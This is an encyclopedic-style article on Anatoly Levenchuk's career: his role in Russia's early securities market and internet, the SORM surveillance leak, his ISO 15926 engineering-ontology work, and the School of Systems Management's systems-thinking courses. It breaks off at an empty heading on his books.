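# Anatoly Levenchuk: a career from Soviet computing to the School of Systems Management

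## Who is Anatoly Levenchuk, and what did the early career consist of?

Anatoly Levenchuk (born 1958, known online as "ailev") is a Russian consultant, textbook author and blogger, and the scientific head of the School of Systems Management, which teaches working engineers and managers. Most of Levenchuk's later work is in systems engineering and ontology. Systems engineering is the discipline of designing and building a complex system as a whole, across specialties and over the system's whole life. In engineering and computing, an ontology is an explicit description of the kinds of things in a subject area and how they relate. Levenchuk came to both fields after careers in Soviet programming and the Russian stock market.

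The record of Levenchuk's life before 1994 is mostly his own account, given in two biographies. TechInvestLab's *Levenchuk Anatoly* is on the website of the Moscow firm he founded in 1999, and Ontolog Forum's more recent *Anatoly Levenchuk* is on the site of a community for people who work with ontologies. The newer biography repeats much of the older one almost word for word, so the two count as one source. Journalists began covering him in the 1990s, and their reports mostly confirm his account, with a few corrections.

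### Rostov

Levenchuk comes from Rostov-on-Don, a city of about a million people in southern Russia, and took a degree in chemistry at Rostov State University. After graduating, he worked in the university's research computer centre and later ran a group of programmers at Rostov Medical College. In 1987 he founded the Rostov City Computer Science Club and became its head. TechInvestLab counts the club among the first free-market enterprises in the city. During the same period, he developed 13 lecture courses for Rostov's programmers.

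The Independent's *Cyber-snoops threaten Russia's new 'praivesi'* describes Levenchuk as a chemist who became a programmer and then an economic researcher. That matches the biography, though the account presumably came from Levenchuk, whom the reporter visited in 1998.

### A stock market from nothing

In 1989 Levenchuk moved to Moscow and became a management consultant to companies and government agencies. He also co-founded InfoMir, which continued his earlier work in Rostov, and was its president in 1989–1990. InfoMir worked with the mechanics and mathematics faculty of Moscow State University on a software environment for teaching computer science.

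From 1990 to 1999 Levenchuk worked mainly on the securities market, meaning the trade in shares and similar assets. The country did not yet have such a market when he began, but it did have commodity exchanges. *Soviets Learn Art of the Deal* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) describes brokers at the Russian Commodities and Raw Materials Exchange raising coloured cards over 100,000 jars of mayonnaise, 65 tons of sheet steel and a Porsche. Levenchuk advised that exchange's management on corporate governance. In 1990–1991 he also founded and led an Association of Securities Market Participants, and he was still using an e-mail address from it decades later. Shortly before the coup of August 1991 he founded the Institute for Commercial Engineering, which he ran until September 1996.

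As part of privatisation, in autumn 1992 the government was giving every citizen, children included, a 10,000-rouble voucher to exchange for shares in state firms (Cook, 1992, *Russian Telecommunications After the Revolution*). By mid-1994 more than 15,000 state enterprises had issued shares for vouchers, according to The Moscow Times' *Markets Emerge From Chaos*. This created a need for records of who owned the shares.

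A registrar keeps the list of a company's shareholders on behalf of that company. Many modern shares are "nondocumentary", meaning they have no paper certificate and exist only as entries in this list, which records how many shares each named holder owns. Under the procedure in VTB Registrar's *Types of operations*, a buyer gets onto the list by opening a personal account and proving their identity, either by signing in front of the registrar's representative or through a notary.

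A depository works for the investor instead of the issuer. According to InvestNova's *Depository services*, it keeps accounts for many owners and records and certifies their rights and each transfer of those rights. The company's register can list the depository as a nominee, with one entry covering all its clients. When one investor sells shares to another and both hold accounts directly with the registrar, the registrar moves the shares between their accounts. If both are clients of the same depository, the depository records the transfer in its own books and the register doesn't change. UniCredit's *Market Profile Russia* still lists the registrar, along with the central depository and the custodians, as a place where an off-exchange share deal can settle.

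Without this machinery, a buyer of shares has little more than a promise. A company that keeps its own list of shareholders can drop an inconvenient one, and a buyer who never gets on the list has no secure way to vote or collect dividends. This was a real danger in Russia, where the government had delayed a securities law for nearly two years and the share market was full of scams, according to The Moscow Times' *No Regulation, No Security in Russian Securities*. One issuer told the newspaper that becoming a shareholder "isn't of much interest to our investors".

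Levenchuk's contribution was partly software and partly new firms. DepoMir-2, a project of 1992–1996, combined a program for registrars and depositories with the document flow their offices had to handle. According to TechInvestLab, it was still serving more than 120 Russian organisations around 2000. The new firms were independent registrars in the Pacific port of Nakhodka (1992), Rostov (1993) and the Siberian oil town of Nizhnevartovsk (1994). They kept shareholder lists so that issuers did not control them. In Nakhodka he also managed what he calls the "conveyor privatisation" of the seven biggest enterprises between August and October 1992, just before vouchers came into use. He organised eleven workshops for registrars and depositories between 1992 and 1998. If the figure of 120 is right, this record-keeping work was probably the most useful thing Levenchuk did in the decade.

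### The "first in Russia" claims

Both biographies give more prominence to a series of firsts, several involving the investment company RINACO: the first nondocumentary public share offerings in Russia (RINACO itself, the television company VKT and the internet provider Relcom, 1990–1991), the first official share quotation (RINACO stock at a dealer called Firsoff, 1992) and the first registrar service (the RINACO Depository, April 1992). Levenchuk also helped found the brokerage RINACO PLUS, by his account one of the five biggest investment houses in Russia in 1995–1998, and sat on the boards of several of these companies.

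Cook's 1992 study independently confirms part of this. It includes a section on the emergence of RINACO, in a chapter on financing networks, and reproduces an advertisement for the Relcom stock offering, so the company existed and at least one of the offerings took place. The date is less certain, because Levenchuk puts the offerings in 1990–1991, while the study containing the advertisement is from autumn 1992 and Levenchuk's seat on Relcom's board also dates from 1992.

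The word "first" is harder to defend without a qualification. Euromoney's *RBC scores first IPO home goal* credits RBC, a media and IT company, with Russia's first domestic IPO (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). RBC placed 16 million shares at $0.83 each on two Russian exchanges on 22 April 2002, more than ten years later, according to RBC Information Systems' *Information bulletin of the RBC Group on Initial Public Offering* (2002). Both claims can be true if Euromoney counted only offerings with a stock-exchange listing, which seems likely. Companies barely had an exchange to list on in 1991. That November, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Can Now Play the U.S. Market* (1991) described Moscow's securities exchange as even more "fledgling" than the new brokerage that belonged to it. It is defensible to say that RINACO, VKT and Relcom sold paperless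 shares to the public before a listing was practical. The only source for the claim that nobody did so earlier is Levenchuk himself.

The same is largely true of the 1992 quotation, which was one dealer's price for one stock. Firm quotations across the market came in the mid-1990s with the Russian Trading System. Its brokers posted binding prices by computer but still traded by telephone, and had ten minutes to report each trade, according to The Moscow Times' *Taming the Wild East*.

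### Advising the regulator

Levenchuk also worked on the rules of the securities market. In 1992 he co-wrote a "Liberal concept of securities market development". He was a member of working groups on the securities law (1994–1995), the disclosure rules of 1996 and a 1997 report about depositories. From 1994 to 1998 he managed REDGAR, a project on information disclosure in the securities market, with the finance ministry, the central bank and the federal securities commission. From October 1996 to August 1999 he advised the commission as a project manager at the International Institute for Law-Based Economy Foundation.

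Levenchuk's memberships do not show how much of the resulting law was his, and others were also involved in building the market. The consultants KPMG, for example, were working with the commission on a computer link between share markets in four cities. But the investigative journalists Soldatov and Borogan, in *Inside the Red Web*, call Levenchuk a well-respected expert on the Russian stock market. They describe him in 1998 fighting Fapsi, the electronic intelligence agency, which wanted to keep as many market details as possible secret. Levenchuk replied that a capital market cannot work without openness.

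### Relcom and the early web

Levenchuk's internet work began at Relcom, the company whose shares he helped to sell. Relcom was a computer network that had reached Finland by telephone line in 1990 and had about 3,000 clients at the time of the 1991 coup. The Finnish link gave its users access to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that predates the web. ibiblio's *USENET in Russian* describes Relcom's own branch of Usenet as a worldwide set of Russian-speaking groups. Levenchuk says that his relcom.infomarket groups, from the beginning of 1991, were the first in the former USSR to be moderated, meaning that a person screened messages before they appeared. No outside account confirms or contradicts this.

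Levenchuk dates InfoMarket, which he calls Russia's first commercial website with information about the securities market, to November 1994. The Internet Society's *History of the Internet in Russia*, a mailing-list post, dates the country's first public internet site to 24 February of that year. There cannot have been many competitors in so narrow a category nine months later, so the claim is plausible but rather small. About 20 more sites followed by 1998, for brokers, exchanges, news agencies and, in February 1996, the securities commission. Soldatov and Borogan write that by 1998 Levenchuk had become "something of a legend" of the early Russian internet.

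### The Moscow Libertarium

One site was non-commercial. Levenchuk was a libertarian, someone who wants the state to intrude as little as possible in the economy and in private life. In 1992 he tried to launch a libertarian party, which never got onto a ballot. He concluded that the ideas needed explaining first, and the web was a cheap way to do it. On 8 August 1994 the site's designer, Peskin (1994), in *Moscow Libertarium*, announced the site to libertarian groups abroad. It held more than 50 articles and other documents, most of them in Russian, on a server with a 64-kilobit line. Peskin named Levenchuk as project leader and the Institute for Commercial Engineering as coordinator. The announcement also mentioned a "Liberal stock market" project, through which Russian liberals were trying to put their views into the securities law. The announcement is therefore evidence from the time,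 rather than a later recollection, that the politics and the consulting were openly connected.

The site became known for one episode. On 10 June 1998 Vika Egorova, an editor at a small magazine about credit cards, received a leaked draft regulation from a contact and brought it to Levenchuk. It concerned SORM, a surveillance system of the FSB, the main successor to the KGB. Every internet provider would have to install a "black box" that let the FSB read its customers' traffic, and would have to pay for it. The FSB would still need a court warrant but would not have to show it to anyone, the provider included. Levenchuk posted the draft on 11 June. (A year later Hamilton (1999), in *Russians Fight for Net Privacy*, dated the leak to late 1998. That must be wrong, because the American press was covering it by September.)

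Levenchuk thought it was impossible to stop the system. He told Soldatov and Borogan that he only wanted to find out whether the security services would follow their own rule about warrants. He published a list of questions for providers to ask FSB officers who came to install the equipment, and some providers used it. He also objected to the cost. *Surfing with the KGB* (Caryl, 1998) reported that Levenchuk expected providers' costs to rise by 10 to 15 percent, and thought the higher prices could drive away hundreds of thousands of Russia's million or so users. His estimate of lost users looks too high, because at about $35 a month, it would mean a fifth or more of all users giving up the internet over $5 or less.

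The providers were angry about the bill but complied. "I won only a year," Levenchuk said afterwards. Relcom, on whose board he had sat until that same year, was among those that installed the boxes. SORM has grown since then. Aris (2025) reports in *Russia's Big Brother SORM mass surveillance system* that it now gives the state access to most Russian telephone calls and online traffic.

### TechInvestLab, electricity and e-government

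In August 1999 Levenchuk founded TechInvestLab as an incubator for internet startups. It took over the activities of the Institute for Commercial Engineering, including the Libertarium and Communiware, a project begun in autumn 1998 to build software for community websites. TechInvestLab later became a consultancy in strategy and engineering data, whose subjects included ISO 15926, an international standard for sharing data about process plants.

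Levenchuk began consulting for large organisations almost at once. From September 1999 to February 2000 he was chief adviser on the reorganisation of Omskenergo, the power company of the Omsk region in Siberia. RAO UES, the national electricity company, was using Omskenergo as a pilot for restructuring the whole power system. Ontolog Forum's biography of Levenchuk lists several other power-sector reforms after this one. It also names him as architect of the "E-government Russia" project in 2003–2005, but does not describe the architecture. The closest thing to corroboration is Studia Humana's *Victor Agroskin*, a profile of his colleague, the vice-president of TechInvestLab, which also lists e-government projects.

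The commission was strange for the man who had published the SORM draft, since a government that puts its dealings with citizens online also learns more about them. Levenchuk nevertheless remained interested in libertarianism. Interviewed with Agroskin by Schumann (2012) in *Libertarians in Russia*, he counted several libertarian intellectual groups in Russia and one party, still unregistered. He said that one of the oldest groups was closely tied to the Austrian school of economics and wanted to develop praxeology, the general theory of human action on which that school builds.

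## What did Levenchuk do in engineering ontology and systems engineering?

Levenchuk explained his move from share registers to engineering data in economic terms. In the 2012 interview with Schumann he said he wanted a language for projects larger than a firm and smaller than a market. Managers can decide what the words in a firm's documents mean, and strangers trading in a market need to agree on little more than the goods and the price. But the many companies that design, supply, build and run a nuclear power station under long contracts have to exchange detailed technical information without a common boss.

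Levenchuk also had a more theoretical motive. He had talked with Gennady Lebedev about giving the economics of Ludwig von Mises a formal ontology. Mises, of the Austrian school, deduced economic laws from the bare fact that people act to reach their ends, which makes his theory an obvious candidate for formal treatment. Psybertron's *Day Job Meets Philosophy*, a blog post by an engineer who worked on ISO 15926, quotes a passage of the interview in which Levenchuk and Agroskin hoped "some day" to model praxeology with their own engineering software, both for theory and for teaching. They thought engineering was a good place to start, and possibly the only field where definitive results were achievable. They do not seem to have moved beyond it, since everything in TechInvestLab's public collection of ISO 15926 tools and documents is about engineering.

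### The problem of describing a plant for decades

ISO 15926 covers process plants, such as refineries and gas terminals, which treat materials in bulk. Part 2 of the standard (ISO 2003) gives a data model for technical information about these plants. It covers the requirements for producing a material through to the control systems, steam supply and buildings. The POSC Caesar Association, a non-profit standards body, started the work and maintains it.

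A plant can easily run for forty years. The designer, the pump manufacturer, the construction contractor and the operator all keep data about it, in different programs with different names for the same things. Twenty programs need 380 one-way translators (20 × 19) to exchange data directly, but only forty if each program translates to and from a common format. The programs also go out of use long before the plant does, so the data must be readable without them. 15926.blog, a guide to the standard, therefore gives its two purposes as exchanging data between computer systems with an unambiguous shared meaning and archiving data.

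A common file format alone would not achieve this, because two firms can use the same format and still mean different things by "pressure". ISO 15926 therefore has a two-level ontology. The upper level consists of very general kinds of thing, such as physical object, activity and event. Below it, libraries of "reference data" define more specific kinds, such as centrifugal pump. A firm describing its plant refers to entries in these libraries. Its supplier can use another program and another language, as long as it refers to the same entries.

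### One position, two pumps

Change over time is the hardest thing about equipment for such a description to handle. ISO 15926 uses 4D extensionalism, the view that physical objects extend through time as well as space, and that two objects filling the same space-time are one object. A pump's impeller is part of the pump in space, and the pump during 2012 is part of it in time, which the standard calls a temporal part or state. In its slides on the approach, POSC Caesar treats both kinds of part the same way, with "temporal part of" as a special case of "part of".

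Suppose a plant's diagrams show a pump at position P-101. Pump A fills the position from 2010 to 2014, and pump B fills it afterwards. Pump A left the factory in 2009 and goes to scrap in 2016, while pump B dates from 2013. The model then contains these objects:

| Object | What it is | Its extent in time |
|---|---|---|
| P-101 | The position, a physical object that stays the same object because of its function | From 2010 |
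| Pump A | One particular machine | 2009–2016 |
| Pump B | Another particular machine | From 2013 |
| A at P-101 | A temporal part of pump A and also of P-101 | 2010–2014 |
| B at P-101 | A temporal part of pump B and also of P-101 | From 2014 |
| The replacement | An event, which has no duration and marks where one state ends and the next begins | A moment in 2014 |

In this model, the position P-101 is a physical object that consists of pump A from 2010 to 2014 and pump B from 2014 on. If the swap takes two days, P-101 has a two-day gap.

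The two histories overlap while the pump is installed. If a technician measures a bearing's vibration in 2013, the reading belongs to "A at P-101", so it is part of both pump A's history, which matters to whoever repairs the machine, and P-101's history, which matters to whoever runs the plant. To find out which pump was at P-101 in March 2012, a program looks for the part of P-101 that covers that month and then for the machine that shares that part. A simpler database might have one record for P-101 with a field for the serial number, and overwriting that field in 2014 would erase the record of which pump was there in 2012.

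The extensional half of the doctrine helps merge data. The operator may have a record for "the first occupant of P-101" and the repair firm one for "pump A's first posting". Both records describe something that occupies the same region of space-time, so they describe one object, and a program can combine them.

The 4D approach also has a logical advantage. "Pump A was installed at P-101 from 2010 to 2014" relates four things and is true only of a certain period. Temporal parts allow it to be split into short statements that are true without a date attached: this state is part of pump A, this state is part of P-101, this state begins in 2010. RDF and OWL, the standard languages for putting ontologies on the web, are built from such statements, each linking two things. Leal (2005), in *ISO 15926 "Life Cycle Data for Process Plant"*, argued along these lines that the 4D approach lets engineers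 express information in first-order logic, and so in RDF and OWL.

The drawback is that users have to create an extra object for every period they want to describe, which few engineers would do unprompted. The OWL version of the ontology (ISO, 2018) still included an annex on the difference between a whole-life individual and a state.

The definition also raises a philosophical difficulty. If a contractor assembles a pump in place and it stays there until both pump and position disappear together, the two fill exactly the same space-time, so by the definition they are one object. Yet an engineer would want to say that a different pump could have stood there, which is true of the position but not of the pump. The standard does allow for things that are only possible, including planned and required equipment, because designers need to describe a plant before it exists. But one of its critics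 thought it did not handle possibility well.

### Nuclear power and shipbuilding

Levenchuk brought these ideas to two heavy industries. Ontolog Forum lists him as principal consultant of a systems engineering reform in the nuclear industry in 2008–2011, and of a "semantic equipment catalog" in shipbuilding in 2011. TechInvestLab's *About Us* lists clients in both industries, including Rosenergoatom, which operates Russia's nuclear power stations; VNIIAES, a research institute that serves those stations; and the shipbuilding company Sudoexport, presumably the customer for the catalog.

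In a semantic equipment catalogue, each item has a class and a set of properties defined in a shared library. A program can then find every valve that meets a given requirement, even if the suppliers name the properties differently, whereas an ordinary catalogue is text for people to read. The commission was a sensible use of the method because shipyards buy from many suppliers.

It is harder to tell whether "reform" is accurate. The client list is evidence that central organisations in the nuclear industry hired Levenchuk, but it comes from his own firm. Neither the list nor the biography describes what those organisations did differently afterwards.

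### The software and the method library

TechInvestLab's own products are much better documented, since anyone can download them. The firm worked on engineering data from 2008, and by June 2011 it was presenting a software project called .15926 (pronounced "dot 15926"). According to TechInvestLab's *Data Integration Standard ISO 15926*, the aim was a platform for "ontology programming". The .15926 Platform is a set of libraries and interfaces that programmers can use to build their own applications. TechInvestLab built the .15926 Editor on the platform to demonstrate its capabilities.

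The Editor opens existing reference data, checks them for errors, and helps engineers create new data, for instance by converting a spreadsheet. The user describes once how the columns correspond to patterns in the ontology, and the program applies this mapping to every row. Users who can program in Python can also write their own searches and checks. TechInvestLab wanted the Editor to become for ISO 15926 what Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, is for OWL.

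According to November 2012 answers to a survey of ontology tools on Ontolog Forum, version 1.2 of the Editor could handle large data sets that most public tools could not, and it could search for violations of a rule. It could not work out what followed logically from an ontology or verify that two ontologies were compatible. Its change-tracking functions were still in early testing.

Version 1.43 followed in February 2014, with a four-volume manual, and a third beta of version 1.5 in September. That beta is the last release in TechInvestLab's list, and the public source-code repository begins with it, according to the firm's notes there. Only some built-in extensions had been open source in 2012, so the firm seems to have opened the whole program, under the GNU Lesser General Public License, at about the time it stopped developing it.

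Outsiders saw the software at work in September 2014, when TechInvestLab took part in a demonstration for members of Fiatech, an industry consortium that was testing whether ISO 15926 could be used to send equipment requirements from a buyer to a manufacturer. The contractor prepared a request for quotation in Engineering Base, a commercial program from Aucotec, and imported the manufacturer's reply into it. TechInvestLab published the sample data and a step-by-step guide so that others could repeat the manufacturer's part. The demonstration is better evidence than the firm's 2012 report on the Platform's compliance with the standard, because TechInvestLab chose the test methods for that report itself and said that nobody else had reviewed it.

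Most engineering knowledge is in documents written for people, and typing it into an ontology by hand is slow. TechInvestLab partly addressed this with TabLan (short for TabLan.15926), a table language. An analyst who understands the document rewrites its content as rows in a fixed form, and the Editor turns the rows into ISO 15926 data, so the software handles the ontology's more difficult categories. For example, the requirement "the pump shall deliver 50 cubic metres an hour" might become a row with separate cells for the pump, the property, the number and the unit.

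A person still had to read every sentence. In 2012 TechInvestLab began a project with ABBYY, a Russian language-technology company, to automate this step as well. ABBYY's program Compreno analysed the grammar and meaning of sentences in a technical document, and the researchers compared its output with formal models of the same text prepared by hand. If the two were close enough, software could convert Compreno's analysis into a table of simple statements, which TabLan could then process. The presentation of August 2012 contains only preliminary comparisons, and TechInvestLab's collection has no later results, so the firm evidently never got a working product from the project.

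PraxOS, another TechInvestLab project, was a library of methods. It fits Levenchuk's interest in situational method engineering, which means assembling a way of working for each project from reusable pieces instead of imposing one procedure on all projects. This requires someone to collect and describe the pieces first. The name presumably refers to praxeology. Because PraxOS dealt with descriptions of what people do, it was closer to Levenchuk's original interest in economics than the Editor, which dealt with descriptions of equipment.

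### Is ISO 15926 an ontology at all?

The best-known attack on ISO 15926 predates TechInvestLab's work on the standard. In March 2006 Matthew West, one of its developers, presented it at a meeting in the United States as an upper ontology for general use, far beyond oil and gas. Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, replied in *Against Idiosyncrasy in Ontology Development* (2006) that it was not an ontology. Smith had created a rival upper ontology, so he was not a neutral judge, but many of the examples he took from the standard are hard to defend.

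Some criticisms concern basic workmanship. The standard defines an integer number as an arithmetic number "that is an integer number", which is circular. It has a term "class_of_cause_of_beginning_of_class_of_individual", although by its own account classes do not have beginnings. Of its 201 terms, 88 have the form "class of X", often without a term for X itself. For example, it includes "class of person" but not "person".

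Other objections are more fundamental. The standard bases its classes on a theory of sets that can contain themselves, which Smith compared to using quantum field theory to balance a chequebook. It refers to possible objects but includes no logic of possibility, although standard ones exist. It also doesn't treat qualities or roles as things in their own right, and represents a colour or a length by relating the object to a number or a string of characters. Smith concluded that ISO 15926 was really a coding scheme, like the notation for recording chess moves, which is useful but is not a theory of chess.

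The standard's defenders do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. The closest is a remark in Psybertron's *Definition as a Coffin?*, by the engineer who wrote about the interview. He recalls that the modelling work was above all pragmatic. Its developers wanted engineers to be able to say anything useful about anything, and did not want to overreact to anomalies such as Russell's paradox, the contradiction that arises from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This aim explains the standard's unusual set theory but does not justify its circular definitions.

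Smith did not argue against temporal parts, and he left open whether ISO 15926 served the industry it was developed for. Nothing in his paper refutes the pump example. His objections therefore matter little for an equipment catalogue for shipyards, but they are a much more serious problem for the hope of modelling praxeology, because a theory of human action can hardly do without persons and their roles.

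Even in industry, the standard achieved less than its formal logic was meant to make possible. NIST, the American standards institute, reported in 2013 that pilot projects had shown the potential benefits, but that wide and affordable use might need better methods, tools and testing. It said the existing modelling method was scattered across approved and draft documents. Agroskin has admitted that in practice ISO 15926 worked as a common dictionary, without automated reasoning. This fits the "no" answers in the tool survey and concedes much of Smith's criticism. A common dictionary is still useful when a hundred firms have to build one plant, but they could probably have had one with far less philosophy. Levenchuk later wrote that people fix the meanings of terms statistically, through use, which is an awkward view for someone who builds formal dictionaries.

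### The Russian chapter of INCOSE

While working on data standards, Levenchuk also helped to set up the Russian chapter of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the field's main professional body. *About Us* calls him "a founder", which is more exact than Ontolog Forum's statement that he founded the chapter, since Agroskin was also a founder and served as secretary of its board. Neither page gives the year.

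Levenchuk was the chapter's president for a two-year term and then became its research director. Psybertron's author, who knew him through ISO 15926, independently remembers him as its chair. *Левенчук Анатолий*, a speaker's biography for the software-testing conference SQA Days, still lists him as research director and credits him with more than thirty years in consulting. He began consulting in 1989, so the biography dates from about 2019 or later, and he was research director long after the nuclear work.

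The Russian chapter lost its standing within INCOSE after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022, Kowalski (2022) announced in *INCOSE Sanctions Compliance* that INCOSE, as an American corporation, had to comply with US sanctions. INCOSE suspended individual and corporate memberships, partnerships, product sales, information sharing and the formation of chapters in the sanctioned territories, which included Russia. The notice did not name the existing Russian chapter, but a chapter can do little once its members are suspended. INCOSE (2026) counted nearly 28,000 members and associates at the end of 2025, and its list of the 88 countries where members lived did not include Russia.

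## What does the School of Systems Management teach, and what are the main books?

By the time INCOSE suspended its Russian members, Levenchuk was mainly a teacher. According to SQA Days, he had spent about a decade on "education for the educated": university courses in systems thinking, and the textbooks, exercises and online courses he wrote for them. In slides on systems thinking in enterprise engineering, he called the School of Systems Management fitness training for professional thinking and complained that everyone else taught only "antique" thinking. The professions he had in mind were management, systems engineering and dance.

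### The school and Aisystant

Tseren Tserenov signs Aisystant's *Preface* to the introductory course as founder and managing partner. Levenchuk is the scientific head, so he is presumably responsible for the content while Tserenov runs the business. It is unclear whether Levenchuk was also a founder.

The founding date is uncertain too. The school was certainly running in 2019, when it published payment instructions for an online course (Школа системного менеджмента's *Как оплатить доступ к Онлайн-курсу "Системное мышление 2019"*). The instructions included a workaround for students in Ukraine, which had blocked the Russian payment service, so the audience was not only Russian. Levenchuk's slides are probably a little older, because they treat a 2016 version of ArchiMate, a language for diagramming organisations, as current.

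In 2019 Aisystant was the name of the school's course platform, which students reached through the school's web domain. It has since become the school's English name, which Levenchuk gives as his affiliation, and is also the name of the school's AI bot. The Russian name was still in use in May 2024. In July 2026 the English front page, Aisystant's *Agency By Design*, listed three self-paced programmes: an introduction to systems thinking, "systems self-development" and "self-development practices". It offered no degree and presented that as an advantage. An English-speaking visitor could easily mistake the school for a self-improvement business, because the front page doesn't mention the engineering and management courses.

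### Six courses in paying attention

The full programme is more technical. As Levenchuk explains in *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking* (2023), each of its six courses trains students to direct their attention to something:

1. Ontological modelling: to objects that an explicit ontology picks out, instead of whatever happens to catch the eye.
2. Self-collectedness: to the same objects for as long as the work requires, alone or as a team or company.
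3. Systems thinking: to systems.
4. Methodology: to the ways of working of those who make systems.
5. Systems engineering: to the activities and roles in an engineering project.
6. Systems management: to organisations, as systems that make other systems.

This applies the idea behind ISO 15926 to people instead of computers. Two colleagues can talk sensibly about a project if both have learned to look for the same kinds of thing. Students apply the ontology deliberately at first and later out of habit. If the ontology causes trouble in practice, Levenchuk counts that as evidence against it and a reason to correct it.

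The course names vary. ailev's *Towards a Third-Generation Systems Ontology*, the blog version of the paper, calls the first course "Ontology and Communication". "Self-collectedness", "composure" and "coherence" seem to be translations of one Russian word, *sobrannost*. Aisystant's *Systems Thinking Education*, the English course site, puts modelling and composure in the first semester, and systems thinking and methodology in the second. In the third, students describe all the systems in a project together, according to Aisystant's *How to Think About Systems*.

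Tserenov's introductory course has seven sections, each with homework, and takes 10–15 hours a week for two months. Most of the homework is filling in tables whose column headings are concepts from the course. Students first complete an example, then add rows from a project at work and a personal one, such as their own teeth or desk. They publish the results in the school's online club, and those who take the course with an instructor get comments. The tables resemble TabLan, but they are meant to change how the student thinks.

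Instructors expect more of students as they advance. In Aisystant's *Stages of Immersion in Systems Methodology Using the "Hammer" Example*, an instructor asks for an example of a physical object and accepts "a hammer" from a student on a preparatory course. Tserenov writes in *What's Next* that the aim is to produce people who can start and lead change in an organisation, for instance as a "Chief Transformation Officer".

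### The intelligence stack

The courses are based on the intelligence stack, Levenchuk's ordered list of general thinking disciplines for getting better at unfamiliar problems. The version he presented at a conference for analysts in July 2023 had sixteen, listed here from the bottom up: conceptualisation, composure, semantics, mathematics, physics, theory of concepts, ontology, algorithmics, logic, rationality, research, aesthetics, ethics, rhetoric, methodology and systems engineering.

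Systems thinking is missing from this list, although the school teaches it. In 2020 Levenchuk called it one of the "transdisciplines", or disciplines useful in every profession. By 2024 the school presented it as a result of the others. In Aisystant's *Conceptual Minimum of a Modern Person*, a chapter of the course, physics supplies the term "system", ontology supplies the levels of parts within parts, methodology covers how one system creates another, and engineering covers the means of doing so.

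Levenchuk and the school have three reasons for teaching general disciplines before professional ones. One is that higher disciplines depend on lower ones, as integrals depend on arithmetic. Students first learn to put thoughts into words, then to keep their attention on those thoughts, and then to distinguish thoughts, words and the things they refer to. Students who know nothing of concepts, logic or ethics are not ready to study rhetoric.

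Another reason is that a project involves contractors, suppliers, buyers and officials, and nobody can learn all their professions. But a person can learn once how to work out what someone else is doing and why, and use that skill in every later project.

General knowledge also stays current longer. According to Levenchuk's slides, the thinking of engineers, managers and entrepreneurs changes quickly and follows fashion, systems thinking and computational thinking change slowly, and rational thinking and its logical foundations are the most stable.

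The argument from economy is the most convincing, though it depends on whether people who learn a general method in class apply it to problems that look different. The homework on students' own projects is a sensible way to encourage this. The comparison with arithmetic is weaker. Nobody can do integrals without arithmetic, but plenty of people speak persuasively without having studied logic, and it is hard to see why an engineer would need to study aesthetics first. The argument from stability is also awkward for a school that warns students against textbooks published before about 2017. Aisystant's answer is that basic methods used to last for centuries but can now change within a lifetime. That may be true, but it would mean that students have to learn the basic methods more than once.

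The school also makes claims that go well beyond its evidence. According to the same chapter, a trained person without talent will "easily outperform" an untrained one with it, and inborn IQ matters little. The supporting example is Mowgli, the boy raised by wolves, who could not even have learned to speak. This is evidence that some education is better than none, but not that these sixteen disciplines are better than an ordinary engineering degree. According to the chapter, "requirements" also no longer exist in modern engineering. Levenchuk's own slides had still included them in a diagram of a project, and TechInvestLab's 2014 demonstration was entirely about them.

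### Three generations of systems thinking

Levenchuk's 2023 paper contains the central idea of the teaching. It divides the history of systems thinking into three generations, each of which keeps the earlier ideas and adds to them.

The first began in the 1940s with the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who treated the whole world as interacting systems. A system in this sense has parts, which have parts of their own, and the whole can do what no part can. For example, a clock can show the time, which none of its gears can do alone. This ability can be seen only while the system is working in its surroundings, since a dismantled clock doesn't show the time.

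Levenchuk uses a pair of scissors to show how to divide a system into parts. The user divides them into a cutting unit and a handle, while the factory divides them into two halves and a screw. Both lists are complete, but they do not match, because each half includes one blade and one side of the handle. If users complain that the handle is uncomfortable, the factory must change both halves. The user's division is functional and describes the scissors in use, while the factory's is constructional and describes how to make them.

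Levenchuk says students find the functional division harder. When they hear "parts", they tend to imagine an exploded diagram, like those in camera repair manuals, with the components drawn apart. The diagram shows what to assemble but not what the parts do to each other when the camera takes a picture.

The second generation came from systems engineering and added the people who build the system. Biologists can describe an animal's life cycle without mentioning a factory, since animals grow and reproduce by themselves. Levenchuk's slides give the liver fluke as an example and note that engineered systems do neither. Someone has to make a pair of scissors, and someone else has to build the factory. These people have different concerns, so they need different descriptions of the same object. International standards for systems engineering eventually specified how to organise these descriptions,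 and ISO 15926 gave the approach a formal ontology.

Levenchuk, who spent years on an ontology editor, dates the peak of this work to 2008–2013, when he was working on it himself at TechInvestLab. He admits that interest then faded and that semantic technologies "remain niche".

In the third generation, the design itself keeps changing. The "waterfall" model of engineering assumed one pass from idea through design, manufacture and use to scrap. Software firms now release new versions continually, and rocket makers test the next version of an engine before the current one has flown. Levenchuk compares this to evolution, except that an animal carries its genes inside it, whereas a manufacturer keeps the design, which he calls the "memome", in digital form outside the product. In nature, trying out a better claw takes a whole new crab, but engineers can test many versions of a part in simulation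 and fit the best one to an existing product, if the product is modular enough.

This gives three time scales:

- Operation: one pair of scissors cuts paper.
- Construction: the factory makes a pair to a given design.
- Evolution: the manufacturer keeps revising the design.

Levenchuk uses the scissors only for the first two, but the example extends to the third. Over twenty years, every pair from the first batch may go to landfill and every part may change shape, while the product line survives. Different people look after different scales. Developers want new features soon. Architects divide the system into modules that depend on each other as little as possible, so that it will still be easy to change years later. Levenchuk expects developers and architects to quarrel and thinks this is productive.

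Up to this point, the paper summarizes well how engineering has changed, and the distinction between the time scales is useful to anyone who runs a project. The rest is more speculative. Levenchuk wants one theory for systems of every size, from molecules to societies, and proposes to build it from recent physics and biology, including active inference. One component is the physicist David Deutsch's constructor theory. A constructor is anything that can repeatedly change its surroundings while staying the same, such as a catalyst, a robot or a person, so the theory could describe the builders of the second generation. Another component is the work of Vitaly Vanchurin and colleagues, who treat evolution as a form of learning. In their account, conflicts between levels of a system, called frustrations, drive evolution, and new levels appear as evolution reduces these conflicts.

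Levenchuk also wants to describe the operations that put wholes together, rather than describe parts and wholes through "eternal classes." This breaks with ISO 15926, which is full of such classes. But the paper only lists what such an ontology should contain, without building one. The components use different mathematical languages, and Levenchuk leaves translating between them to future research. Part of his hope that a shared ontology will emerge rests on the weak evidence that many of the researchers are in touch with each other.

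### The books

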